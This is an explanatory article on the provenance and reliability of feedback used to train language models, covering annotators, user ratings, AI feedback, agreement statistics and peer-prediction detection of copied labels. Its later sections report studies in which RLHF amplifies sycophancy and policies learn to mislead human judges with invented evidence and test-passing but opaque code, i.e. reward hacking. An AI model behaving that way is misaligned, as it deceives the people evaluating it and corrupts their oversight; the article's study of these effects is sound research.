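# Where the feedback that trains language models comes from, and how far it can be traced

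## What is a supervision signal, and what does its provenance include?

Developers first train a large language model on a huge corpus to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). The result, called a base model, continues whatever text it receives. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives an example. Prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B named George W. Bush and then produced text about the governor of Florida, a plant-breeding treaty and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI built on the same base model, gave Bush's name and dates in office and stopped.

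A supervision signal is any information used in training to show which output the developers want: an example answer, a preference between two answers, a score, a test result, or the probabilities that another model assigns to each token. Post-training, which covers all the training after text prediction, requires someone to mark what is good, whereas in text prediction the next word of the corpus serves as the answer.

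### The stages of post-training

Developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from demonstrations (prompts paired with good answers) by predicting the answers token by token. Preference fine-tuning comes next, and its signal is a judgment that one of two answers to the same prompt is better. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the model generates answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. A newer stage also uses reinforcement learning, but the score comes from a verifier, such as a program that runs unit tests or compares a final answer with the known solution.

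OpenAI's InstructGPT set the pattern for the first two. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors as annotators, people paid to write, compare or grade outputs. The demonstration data covered about 13,000 prompts. For another dataset, of 33,000 prompts, the annotators ranked answers that models had written. The last step used 31,000 prompts and no human labels. The policy, meaning the model in training, wrote answers, and a reward model trained on the rankings scored them. Annotators preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters.

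These signals carry different amounts of information. A demonstration sets a target for every token, but it shows only one way to answer. A preference also shows what to avoid, but it doesn't identify which sentence made the difference. A verifier often returns a single pass or fail for a long piece of work. On-policy distillation, common in 2026 training recipes, gives much denser feedback because a teacher model rates every token the student writes.

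### From preferences to a score

Reinforcement learning needs a number, and annotators supply choices. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model. It assumes that each answer has some positive strength p, and that A beats B with probability p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). Writing each strength as e raised to a score r, and dividing through, gives

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

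The function σ is the sigmoid, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 0.5, a lead of one point gives 0.73, and a lead of three gives 0.95.

In a reward model the score comes from a neural network, usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number. Training looks for the parameters θ under which the recorded choices are most probable. That amounts to minimising, on average over all pairs,

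loss(θ) = −log σ(r_θ(x, y_c) − r_θ(x, y_r)),

where x is the prompt, y_c the chosen answer and y_r the rejected one. If the model already scores the chosen answer one point higher, the loss is 0.31. If it has the two the wrong way round by one point, the loss is 1.31, and the correction is larger. Ouyang and colleagues showed annotators four to nine answers at a time, so that one ranking yielded between 6 and 36 pairs.

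The policy then learns to earn a high score, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model that supervised fine-tuning produced:

reward = r_θ(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x)).

Here π is the probability that the policy gives to the answer, π_SFT is the probability under the earlier model, and β is the strength of the penalty. The penalty is needed because the reward model only approximates the annotators' judgments, and a policy optimised too hard against it will produce answers that the reward model wrongly scores highly.

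Only differences between scores matter in this scheme. Adding ten to every score leaves the loss unchanged, so a high score does not mean that an answer is correct. Being labelled "chosen" doesn't mean that either. As Lambert points out in *Preference Data*, both answers in a pair may be wrong, with the chosen one only better than the other. The loss also has no term for who made the choice. Choices by a careful expert, a user in a hurry and a language model all enter it as a prompt with two ranked answers. Telling them apart later requires a separate record.

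### The four sources

Supervision signals come from paid annotators, users, models and verifiers. Annotators write prompts and demonstrations and compare or grade answers, often through a vendor that agrees on detailed instructions with the developer. Users supply prompts, thumbs up or down, and choices between two answers that a product shows side by side. Models can do nearly everything annotators do. Preferences, scores and critiques from a model are called AI feedback, and Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic published in 2022, was an early large-scale use of it. Verifiers check outputs, and developers can also turn the results into preferences by pairing a correct solution with an incorrect one. Some pairs need no judge. In Lambert's example, a developer asks a model for a poem about a goldfish twice, once with the constraint that every sentence starts with g and once without it, and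 labels the first poem as the better one.

The mix of human and model-generated data has changed a lot since 2022, when annotators supplied both the demonstrations and the rankings for InstructGPT. In 2024, Tülu 3 used about a million demonstrations, most of them written by models, then about a million preference pairs and some 10,000 prompts with verifiable rewards. Lambert, in *Lecture 7*, attributes the change to GPT-4-class models, because earlier models were too unreliable to generate or judge training data. Recipes from 2026 use model-generated data at most stages. The custom instruction data in the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) combines human-written prompts with synthetic instructions from stronger models. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) describes training on a blend of human and synthetic demonstrations, then distillation from a teacher, then reinforcement learning using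 reward models, verifiers and task success. According to Lambert, leading labs still treat human preferences as a competitive advantage.

### What a full record contains

*PROV-DM* (2013), a standard from the web standards body W3C, defines provenance broadly, as a record of the people, institutions, things and activities that produced, influenced or delivered a piece of data. This includes instructions, which the standard calls plans and which have their own provenance because they can change over time. Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Data Trail*, use the word more narrowly, for origin and creation, and put later transformations under lineage. The broad sense is more useful for feedback, because a filter can change a dataset as much as a new set of annotators would. "Lineage" can then refer to the chain of earlier datasets and models from which a dataset descends.

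A full record of a supervision signal should let a reader answer seven questions.

- **Who wrote the prompt?** InstructGPT's first prompts came from annotators, and most later ones from customers who were trying out earlier versions of the model. What those customers happened to want therefore shaped what the model practised.
- **Which model wrote the answers?** Preferences work best when they concern answers from the policy or a close relative. "Human" data can also mean several things here. *RLHF Workflow* (2024) lists the writer and the judge of open preference datasets separately: in HH-RLHF and HelpSteer people judged answers by models, while in SHP people did both jobs.
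- **Who or what judged them?** This may be an annotator, a user, a model or a program, and it matters whether anyone gave a second opinion. For reasons of cost, most InstructGPT comparisons had only one annotator.
- **Under which instructions?** Ouyang and colleagues told annotators to put helpfulness first when labelling training data, and truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. The same person could properly give opposite verdicts on the same two answers.
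- **Against what check?** Tests have authors as well. In the coding pipeline of *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), one agent picks a starting point in a real project and decides what to test, another prepares the environment and the test code, several more attempt the task, and an inspector looks for errors and loopholes in the result.
- **With what rights?** A user may have agreed to training but not to publication. Lambert notes that the default contracts of data vendors often forbid releasing what the customer has bought.
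- **What filtering followed?** The team behind *RLHF Workflow* dropped pairs whose scores lay close together, on the ground that such preferences tend to be noisy. What remains is a cleaner dataset with fewer hard cases in it.

A short label can leave out much of a signal's provenance, as in this invented example. A user asks a chatbot for a brief email to a landlord who has not returned a deposit. Answer A is polite and asks for a payment date. Answer B is just as polite and adds that the law requires repayment within 30 days. Before an annotator compares the two, another model reads the prompt and drafts a rubric, a list of grading criteria: the email should be courteous, stay under 150 words and cite the legal deadline. The annotator picks B. The training file stores the prompt, the two answers and the choice, with the label "human feedback". The full record would look like this:

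| Question | Entry |
|---|---|
| Who wrote the prompt? | A user of the chatbot; software then removed names and addresses |
| Which model wrote the answers? | A recent version of the policy wrote both |
| Who or what judged them? | One annotator, working for a vendor |
| Under which instructions? | The developer's general guidelines, plus a rubric that a second model drafted |
| Against what check? | None; nobody looked up the deadline |
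| With what rights? | The user accepted terms that allow training; the vendor's contract forbids publication |
| What filtering followed? | A third model compared the answers too, and the developer kept only pairs on which it agreed with the annotator |

"Human feedback" is accurate for the row on who judged, but the reason for the judgement comes from a line of the rubric that a model wrote. That line is faulty because deadlines for returning deposits vary by place, the user never mentioned a place, and the rubric rewards citing any deadline, right or wrong. If the same model drafts similar lines for every letter of complaint, thousands of honest human choices will be biased in the same direction, and adding annotators would not average out the error. The filter makes this worse, because an annotator who spotted the problem and chose A would have disagreed with the third model, and the developer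 would have discarded that choice.

Real pipelines are at least this mixed. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), the stage called RLHF uses annotators' preferences from the HelpSteer3 dataset, votes by visitors to the public comparison site Arena, and synthetic safety data, with a language model as the reward model. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) also uses the name RLHF for a stage in which a reward model compares each of the policy's answers with a fixed answer from another company's model and averages the scores over a set of rubrics. Several groups of people shaped even InstructGPT, the pipeline here that relied most on human feedback. Ouyang and colleagues say their model reflects the preferences of their annotators, most of them English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, and of the researchers who wrote the instructions and the customers who sent the prompts.

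### Origin, reliability and traceability

People arguing about training data often confuse three properties that can vary independently. Origin is who or what produced a signal. Reliability is how often the signal is right about what it is supposed to measure. Traceability is whether someone can later follow the signal back to its source and forward into the models trained on it.

Labels from people are not necessarily reliable. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that many annotations do not record a settled preference, because people readily answer questions they have no opinion on, or form an opinion on the spot from how the question is put. When the researchers removed the most inconsistent annotators from RLHF data, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. A label can therefore depend on whose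 answers a developer keeps, though this result does not show which answers were right. Agreement between annotators, which was about 73% for InstructGPT, does not show that either, since two people using the same faulty rubric will agree with each other.

A signal can also be reliable when its origin is unknown. For example, a proof checker can confirm a correct proof even if nobody knows who wrote it. A complete record doesn't make a signal true, either. The table above accounts for every step in the deposit example, but the 30-day deadline may still be wrong. W3C treats provenance as evidence that people can use to judge quality. One of its examples is a used car's history, from the factory through its owners to its last service. A buyer would want that history but would still need to test the car.

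Most provenance records contain far less detail than the table. *RM-OPD* (2026), which trains reward models on about 74,000 preference pairs, records each pair's provenance as a source name, and one name, "math_rlvr mixture", covers 24,277 of the 25,000 mathematics pairs. Following such a name further back is slow. *Tracing the Roots* (Li, Shang and colleagues, 2026) found that developers rarely build post-training datasets from scratch, and that the details of what went into them are scattered across papers, project pages and blogs in no standard format. Human preference data is even harder to examine from outside. As of 2026, Lambert knows of no open model released with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

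An incomplete provenance record makes errors in the feedback harder to fix. Suppose the chatbot's developer discovers six months later that some of its rubrics rewarded made-up deadlines. With the full record, it can find every pair judged under those rubrics, send those pairs to new annotators and retrain the reward model. If the record contains only the words "human feedback", the developer cannot tell which pairs are affected, so it has to recheck them all or leave the error in.

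## How reliable are judgements from paid people, and are they always made by people?

Developers usually buy human feedback from vendors, companies that recruit annotators, manage their work and deliver the labels. Several people besides the annotator therefore shape a label before it is used in training, starting with whoever writes the instructions.

### From instructions to delivery

The instructions set out the task, its priorities and how to handle difficult cases, and they can require fine distinctions. In InstructGPT's final evaluation, annotators usually had to put truthfulness and harmlessness ahead of helpfulness. They had to make an exception if one answer was much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless, unless the topic was a high-stakes one such as medical or legal advice. Two careful people can easily disagree about what counts as "much" or "slightly". Ouyang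 and colleagues revised confusing instructions during the project. They also dropped a question about whether an answer was potentially harmful, because annotators had to guess too much about how people would use the text.

Annotators agree less when a single verdict has to cover several criteria, so some of what looks like carelessness in their labels comes from a badly posed question. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), annotators who had to weigh helpfulness against harmlessness in one overall preference agreed with each other 61.65% of the time. When they judged the two separately, agreement rose to 69.00% for helpfulness and 66.53% for safety.

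Checks on recruits were fairly light in 2022. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic recruited annotators for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and the freelance site Upwork. At first, about 20 people supplied some 80% of the data. The researchers assessed annotators mainly on how well and how variedly they wrote to the model, guessing that good writers would also be good judges. OpenAI tested its candidates for InstructGPT more directly, comparing their rankings and their flagging of sensitive text with its researchers' own and looking for roughly 75% agreement on each. This kind of test favours people who share the researchers' views, which makes judgements more consistent but narrows the range of opinion.

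By 2025 the larger projects were recruiting annotators with relevant qualifications. For the dataset described in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), Nvidia used more than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions. The vendor Scale AI supplied annotators for general, scientific and coding questions, and another vendor, Translated, supplied those for languages other than English. Annotators needed a relevant degree for science questions and work experience in software engineering for coding questions. A generalist can judge which of two holiday plans reads better but is unlikely to spot a subtle fault in a long program. Wang and colleagues note that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists despite having the strongest models.

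According to Lambert, much human effort now goes into writing prompts and setting tasks at the edge of what models can do. A hard task is useful for training only if something can grade the answers, so the expert who sets it may also have to write the rubric. The expert's judgement then reaches the model being trained through that rubric, where one mistake can spread as widely as the made-up deadline in the deposit example.

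In Lambert's account, a typical contract for preference data lasts about six weeks, with a new batch every week, and vendors book mathematics and coding annotators weeks in advance. The developer uses the first batches for calibration, telling the vendor what the annotators have misunderstood, and expects to discard a larger share of this early data than of later data. By the fourth or fifth week, the team hopes to see the new labels improving the model. If the team isn't ready to use a batch when it arrives, the data can become outdated because the model keeps changing.

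A smaller contract of this kind costs about $500,000, and Lambert thinks that millions of dollars' worth of such data are probably never used in a final model. Pay in a research study gives some idea of the cost per label. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) paid $1.50 or $3 for each judgement on a reading question and $1 to $9 for each judgement on a computer program, with the higher rates for correct answers. HelpSteer3-Preference contains 40,476 samples with at least three judgements each, or more than 121,000 judgements in total. At $3 each, the pay would come to about $364,000, not counting the vendor's margin or any work that Nvidia rejected.

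Nvidia used fixed rules to filter out a good deal of the data. Three to five annotators independently judged each pair of answers on a six-step scale, from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", and gave a short written reason. Nvidia discarded a pair if any annotator marked both answers as invalid. Otherwise it kept the three judgements closest to each other, and discarded the pair if those three were more than two points apart. The remaining judgements still differed by vendor. Scale AI's annotators tended to prefer one answer clearly, while those at Translated tended to rate the two answers as close. Wang and colleagues suspect that one vendor trained its annotators to judge more firmly, though the multilingual prompts may also have been easier, so that the answers differed less in quality.

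### What an agreement rate implies

Preferences come with no answer key, so developers check them by how often annotators agree. There is a simple way to turn agreement into an estimate of accuracy. Suppose that one answer in each pair really is better, that every annotator picks it with the same probability a, and that their mistakes are independent. Two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong:

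P(agree) = a² + (1 − a)².

Solving for a, and assuming that people do better than chance, gives

a = (1 + √(2P − 1)) / 2.

For an agreement rate of 73%, the square root is √0.46, or 0.68, and a is 0.84, so about one label in six would be wrong. The table applies the formula to the early studies. People still quote the 2022 figures, but they are out of date because they concern much weaker models and simpler answers.

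| Study | Whose judgements | Agreement | Accuracy implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ouyang and colleagues, 2022 | Annotators who passed the screening test, with each other | 72.6% | 84% |
| Ouyang and colleagues, 2022 | Annotators who took no screening test, with each other | 77.3% | 87% |
| Bai and colleagues, 2022 | Anthropic's researchers with annotators | about 63% | 75% |
| *Safe RLHF*, 2023 | Annotators with each other, one overall preference | 61.65% | 74% |

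The people who took no screening test agreed with each other more often than those who passed it, which is a reason not to use agreement to measure how well a developer chose its annotators. Anthropic's figure needs separate care because it compares annotators with researchers. If the researchers were right 90% of the time, a 63% match would mean the annotators were right only 66% of the time. Bai and colleagues found that their largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the annotators did, although it had learned from annotators' choices. This would be expected if part of the disagreement was noise that training averaged out.

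HelpSteer3-Preference has a much higher figure, 0.890, but it measures something else. Cohen's kappa is the share of the possible agreement beyond chance that annotators achieve:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If two options are chosen equally often, chance agreement is 50%, so 73% agreement gives a kappa of 0.46. Wang and colleagues used a weighted kappa, which penalises each disagreement by the square of its size, so a disagreement between "better" and "much better" lowers the score very little.

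Nvidia also calculated HelpSteer3's agreement score of 0.890 after the filtering, which can make even random judgements look consistent. If five people each toss a coin to choose between two answers, at least three will always match, so keeping only the three most similar verdicts would produce perfect agreement. HelpSteer3's annotators weren't choosing at random, and its six-step scale makes accidental matches rarer. But the score still measures the consistency of the labels that Nvidia kept, so comparing it with the 73% from 2022 doesn't show progress.

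The formula's weakest assumption is that annotators make mistakes independently. Suppose that in a fifth of all pairs the worse answer looks better, perhaps because it is longer and sounds more confident, and each annotator picks it nine times in ten. In the other pairs, each annotator picks the better answer nine times in ten. Any two annotators will then agree on 82% of pairs, from which the formula gives an accuracy of 90%, but the real accuracy is 74%. Asking more people makes the majority verdict more likely to be right on the ordinary pairs, but also more likely to be wrong on the pairs where the worse answer looks better.

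### When people want different things

The formula also works only if one answer is better. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, analysed what 1,500 people in 75 countries wrote when a survey asked them how an AI system should behave. Truthfulness came up in 49% of the responses, and every other value in less than a quarter. But people meant different things by truthfulness. Some wanted sourced claims that reflect expert consensus, some wanted to hear every side and decide for themselves, and some wanted facts that others might call politically incorrect. These people could all follow the instruction "prefer the more truthful one" and still choose different answers on a disputed topic.

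Of the people who discussed whether a model should behave like a human, 131 wanted it to, 76 wanted it not to, and 22 were undecided. If two people drawn at random from the 207 with a clear view compared a warm, chatty answer with a plain one, and each followed their stated preference, they would agree only about 54% of the time. The formula that converts agreement into accuracy would give 63%, even though nobody had made a mistake. The usual reward model, which gives each answer a single score, would learn the majority's preference and lose the conditions people attached, such as that a model should never sound human unless the user asks for it.

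These responses averaged 40 words, in a survey that took most people about 15 minutes, so they show what came to mind first. The two people who sorted a sample of them into categories agreed with a kappa of only 0.49.

An individual's preference can also be unreliable. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 people on the research platform Prolific compare pairs of chatbot answers and explain their choices. In a fifth of the tasks, the explanation page showed the answer they had rejected, labelled as their choice. Of 200 such swaps, 91% went unnoticed. One participant had picked an answer connecting the name Lucifer with the planet Venus. The same person was then shown the rejected answer, which described Lucifer as a planet, and praised it as specific and accurate.

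The experiment casts doubt on written reasons as a quality check, since people gave fluent reasons for choices they had never made. It doesn't prove that their first choices were arbitrary, because someone who judges well may still forget what they chose. Wu's participants also matched the existing labels in Anthropic's 2022 dataset only 56.1% of the time. If one answer is always better and both groups are equally accurate, that implies each group picks the better answer 67% of the time.

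### Errors that lean the same way

Systematic errors are more dangerous than noise, because the policy can learn them. Lambert lists several that buyers of preference data watch for: a preference for long answers, certain formatting, a good opening whatever follows it, and agreement with what the user already believes. The preferences for length and formatting are easier to detect and to correct in training. The preference for agreement reflects a tendency in the annotators that instructions seldom mention.

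People also reward claims they haven't checked. In 2022, Anthropic told its annotators that lying isn't helpful but didn't expect them to do much fact-checking, and they often preferred answers with web links that didn't work. The reward models trained on their judgements had a similar weakness. On a question about how American presidential elections work, they scored a polished explanation with wrong numbers much higher than an honest "I don't know".

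A reward model can also have biases that don't come from its annotators. When Wu swapped half of the labels in a dataset at random, leaving nothing to learn, the correlation between the reward model's scores and the length of the answers rose from 0.16 to 0.39. A developer whose reward model gives long answers higher scores therefore can't assume that its annotators prefer them.

A small bias in the labels can become a large one in the trained model. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) explain how this happens with sycophancy, here meaning agreement with a user's false belief. In the ideal case, RLHF multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(r/β), where r is the answer's reward and β is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the original model, then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. If answers that agree with the false belief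 get higher rewards on average than answers that correct it, their total probability grows, at least under light optimisation.

As an invented example, suppose the earlier model agrees with a false belief 30% of the time, and annotators choose the agreeing answer in 55% of comparisons. Under the Bradley-Terry model, that preference becomes a score difference of log(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20. With β at 0.1, training multiplies the odds of agreement by e², or about 7.4, so the trained model agrees 76% of the time. This rise doesn't happen when the earlier model is sure of the facts and almost never agrees, because training has hardly any agreeing answers to promote.

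Shapira and colleagues found that such reward gaps were common in their experiments and changed behaviour in every configuration they tried. They propose subtracting a penalty from the reward for answers that agree with the user, just large enough to stop sycophancy from rising above its level before RLHF. To apply the penalty, a developer needs a way to recognise when a user's belief is false.

Wen and colleagues asked whether training on human approval also makes mistakes harder to spot. They used RLHF on two kinds of model with 7 billion parameters. One answered questions about long stories and argued for its answers, and reward models trained on human judgements scored it. The other wrote programs. The researchers had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so they imitated human evaluation. Evaluators in a pilot study had typically written two or three simple tests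 for each program, so the researchers rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests in the benchmark.

Thirty-five freelancers and 10 students judged the outputs, with three minutes for each story question and ten for each program. They approved of more answers after RLHF than before, by 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points depending on the setting, while correctness hardly improved. With one of the reward models, the share of wrong story answers that people accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. For wrong programs, the share rose by 18.3 points. The models had learned to back wrong answers with invented or selective evidence, and to write code that passed simple tests but was hard to read. The time limits surely made errors harder to catch, since a story ran to about 5,000 tokens, more than most people can read in three minutes.

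*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a later re-examination by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, undercuts much of this. They went through the code and found that the training program had cut the stories so short that the policy couldn't have worked out the answer in about 86–88% of cases. The reward models saw no story at all. Since the policy usually couldn't find the correct answer and the reward models couldn't check it, the policy could only learn to sound convincing. The original study's first author replied that the human judges in earlier work hadn't seen the full story either, but those judges had other aids.

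Chandna and colleagues then reran one of the two story settings with a newer model and the full text. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% and the reward hacking disappeared. The reward hacking also disappeared when they used the newer model with the truncated stories, although accuracy stayed close to chance, so the original result seems sensitive to the choice of model as well as to the truncation. They didn't repeat the human study or retrain the programming model, for which the same kind of truncation affected about a third of the problems.

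The experiment by Wen and colleagues is therefore weak evidence of how much ordinary RLHF misleads people. It is still a good example of what happens when neither the policy nor the reward model has the information needed to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Developers can create the same situation without any bug by asking annotators to judge work that the annotators don't have time to check. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead.

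### Undisclosed use of AI

In September 2026 the technology news site 404 Media reported that paid judgements aren't always made by people. For *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) obtained internal documents and spoke to three contractors who help to improve OpenAI's models. On some projects, this work includes reading real users' chats. One contractor said that people are caught using AI and let go "all the time". Another admitted to using it and shared what appeared to be the termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of the work.

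The contractors who review others' work have to catch such cases by eye. An internal document bans AI detection tools as unreliable, and also bans AI translation and the writing assistant Grammarly. Reviewers look for repeated words, typical punctuation and suspiciously fast work, and they must not tell suspects what made them suspicious. Two of the three contractors worked for Mercor, a company that recruits experts for AI developers. Mercor told 404 Media that its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects, that it invests heavily in its own systems for detecting misuse, and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done so. We can't tell from this how common the practice is, because the contractors' estimates are impressions and the people who lost their jobs are only those who were caught.

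The best-known early estimate of how many paid workers use language models comes from Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*. They paid people on Mechanical Turk to summarise research abstracts, recorded their keystrokes and ran a classifier for synthetic text on the summaries. They estimated that 33–46% had used a language model. The figure shouldn't be applied to other kinds of annotation, because summarising only requires turning one text into another, which is easy to hand to a language model. It also dates from the first year of ChatGPT, when fewer people had such tools.

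More recently, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers, of whom 100 had collected free-text answers from online workers. Forty-four of the 100 had seen AI-generated responses in their data. Among those with more than five years of such work, 60% had, which suggests that some of the less experienced researchers had missed them. These figures count researchers, so they don't show what share of the responses came from a model.

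The 44 mostly relied on style and speed, the same clues the reviewers in Cox's report used, and only five had used detection software. More than half removed the suspect responses. Six kept them in the data without any special treatment, and AI text then entered the research as human writing. Nine of the 155 respondents said they had used AI to fill in parts of the survey itself.

When annotators use a model to make their judgements, it causes problems for the developer even if the model's answers are good. The developer has paid human rates for something it could have generated for a fraction of the price. Annotators who consult the same model will also make the same mistakes, and their agreement will look like independent confirmation. Finally, the record will wrongly name a person as the source of a judgement that a model made.

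Cox also spoke to a fourth contractor, who had trained models for various AI companies and had deliberately spoiled the work by choosing between answers at random or picking the worst one. The contractor doubted that this made much difference, because hundreds of others were rating too. We can't estimate how often this happens from one anonymous account.

By the agreement formula, two honest annotators who are each right 84% of the time agree on 73% of pairs. Someone who chooses at random agrees with an honest annotator half the time, and someone who is equally accurate but always reports the opposite choice agrees only 27% of the time. A developer that compares annotators should find either one fairly quickly, provided that several people judge the same pairs.

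### Detecting copied labels without an answer key

A person who copies a model's verdicts is harder to find, because copying raises agreement. A choice between two answers also has no writing style for a reviewer to examine. In *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025) use peer prediction, a family of methods that score people by what their answers reveal about other people's answers. The researchers look for information that annotators share with each other and that a model's label doesn't contain.

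The procedure for preference pairs runs as follows.

1. The developer has a language model label the same pairs, or a sample of them.
2. It sorts the pairs by the model's verdict, putting those where the model chose A in one group and those where it chose B in another.
3. Within a group, it takes a pair that the annotator has judged and picks at random a colleague who judged it too. If the two gave the same verdict, the annotator earns a point.
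4. It then takes a different pair from the same group, again one that the colleague judged. If the annotator's verdict on the first pair matches the colleague's verdict on this unrelated pair, the annotator loses a point.
5. It repeats this over many pairs, averages the results within each group, and weights the groups by their size.

The subtraction in step 4 exposes the copying. Take the pairs where the model chose A, and suppose A is the better answer in 70% of them. Careful annotators with 84% accuracy will choose A in about 64% of these pairs. Two of them will agree 73% of the time on the same pair and 54% of the time on unrelated pairs, so each scores about 0.19. A copier always chooses A, which matches a careful annotator's verdict 64% of the time whether or not they are judging the same pair, so the copier scores zero. Two copiers would get a perfect score on an ordinary agreement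 check, but they also agree on every unrelated pair, so they score zero here too. Random clicking also scores zero, and the saboteur who reverses good judgements scores about −0.19 when compared with a careful annotator.

With more than two possible labels, "the same verdict" is too crude a test. Zhang and colleagues then estimate from the data which combinations of labels turn up together more often than chance. For labels h and l, and the model's verdict k, they calculate

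Δ(h, l, k) = P(h, l | k) − P(h | k) P(l | k),

and count the combination as a match if the result is positive. On a five-point scale, for instance, "slightly better" from one annotator and "much better" from another may count as a match.

The method assumes that the pairs are similar enough to compare and that annotators are alike enough for the developer to pool their answers. It also assumes that people who think carefully have something in common beyond what the model has already captured, which may fail when their values differ widely. The most demanding assumption, needed to rule out every form of cheating, is that the labels from the developer's chosen model account for practically everything that the copied labels share with each other and with the truth. Zhang and colleagues tested this with five language models and found that it generally fails, even when the copier and developer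 use the same model, because two separate runs share something that a third doesn't capture.

A weaker condition is enough against lazier cheating, where a person copies a model's labels or clicks at random on some pairs and judges the rest honestly. The condition is that, after accounting for the model's label, two honest people share more information with each other than copiers share with them or with other copiers. This held in the tests when the developer used the same model as the copiers. When the developer used a different model, copied labels often kept much more in common with human ones. The guarantee doesn't cover someone who forms an opinion first and then blends it with the model's label.

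No dataset records who really cheated, so Zhang and colleagues took existing labels, including 10,461 preference comparisons, and replaced some annotators with simulated cheats that copied a model, chose at random or nearly always gave the most common label. On the preference data, with GPT-4 as the copied model, a randomly chosen honest annotator scored higher than a randomly chosen cheat 85% of the time. When annotators were scored by simple agreement instead, the figure was 65%, and in the worst trials it fell below 50%, meaning that cheats ranked above honest annotators more often than not. The score that used the developer's model usually beat the same score calculated without it, even when the model labelled only half of the pairs.

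An 85% success rate is good enough to decide whose work deserves a closer look, but not to dismiss anyone, since the honest person scores lower in 15% of such comparisons. Some of the original annotators may also have been cheating, which would make the result less clear. The models in the test are old, and the margin may narrow as newer ones come closer to human judgement. GPT-4's preference labels already had more in common with an expert's than two experts' labels had with each other, though this no longer held when the researchers allowed for a second set of GPT-4 labels. The method also needs several people to judge each pair, so it can't be used on datasets like InstructGPT's, where most comparisons had a single annotator.

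## What do users' ratings and behaviour teach a model?

Users judge answers to their own questions, and they often know things an annotator can't, such as whether a suggested repair worked. But they aren't given instructions for judging answers, and most never press a rating button. Developers therefore use both explicit feedback, such as a thumbs up or a choice between two answers, and implicit feedback, which they infer from what users do next.

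### How a reaction becomes training data

When a product shows two answers side by side and the user picks one, the result is already a preference pair. A thumbs up is harder to use because the user saw only one answer. A developer can train a classifier to predict the reaction and use the predicted probability as a reward. Another option is Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which needs only single answers marked good or bad and trains the model to make the good ones more likely and the bad ones less likely.

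*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers at Meta trained a classifier to predict whether users of the Meta AI chatbot would react to an answer with a heart emoji. They trained the classifier, a model with 8 billion parameters, on a million answers labelled 1 if the user had left a heart and 0 if not. Its prediction became one of three rewards, alongside scores for helpfulness and safety from reward models trained on annotators' judgements. The researchers chose hearts partly because they were correlated with continued use. Among new users, a heart rate ten percentage points higher on the first day was associated with 8% higher odds of being active in the second week. For thumbs up, the figure was 5%.

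Users' follow-up messages are also informative. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, looked for turns in which people praised an answer, rephrased their request, pointed out a mistake, corrected it or asked for something missing. A developer can treat a complaint as evidence against the answer, or give it to a stronger model that writes a better answer for training. The second method helped on short test questions but not on longer, more complex ones. Complaints are also hard to find. GPT-4o-mini sorted users' turns into the right one of six categories only 49% of the time.

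| Signal | What a developer can make of it | What can distort it |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs or emoji | A good or bad label for one answer | Few people rate, and silence doesn't mean dislike |
| Choice between two answers | A preference pair | The user may pick either one to get on with the task |
| Retry or rephrased request | A mark against the first answer | The first request may have been unclear |
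| Edit to an answer | A pair in which the edited version wins | The user may have changed only the style |
| Accepted code | A positive reward | Faulty code can look right |
| Continued use | A score for a version of the model | Habit and price also keep people coming back |

### Who leaves feedback, and about what

Only about 0.1% of Meta AI's messages received a heart, so Han and colleagues raised the share of messages with hearts in the training data to 10%. This gave the classifier more examples of hearts, but it didn't make the people who leave them more representative of users. Hearts clustered in emotional conversations with the chatbot, recommendations and personal writing, and users often left them when saying goodbye. A reward model trained on hearts therefore has much less data on exchanges such as a tax question, where the user may read the answer and leave without reacting.

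Unequal response rates can also distort an average. Suppose a chatbot gives 10,000 answers and 8,000 of them satisfy the user. If satisfied users rate 1% of the time and dissatisfied users 4%, the developer receives 80 thumbs up and 80 thumbs down. The approval rate is 50%, although 80% of the answers were satisfactory. If a redesign makes the thumbs-up button easier to find, the approval rate will rise even though the model hasn't changed.

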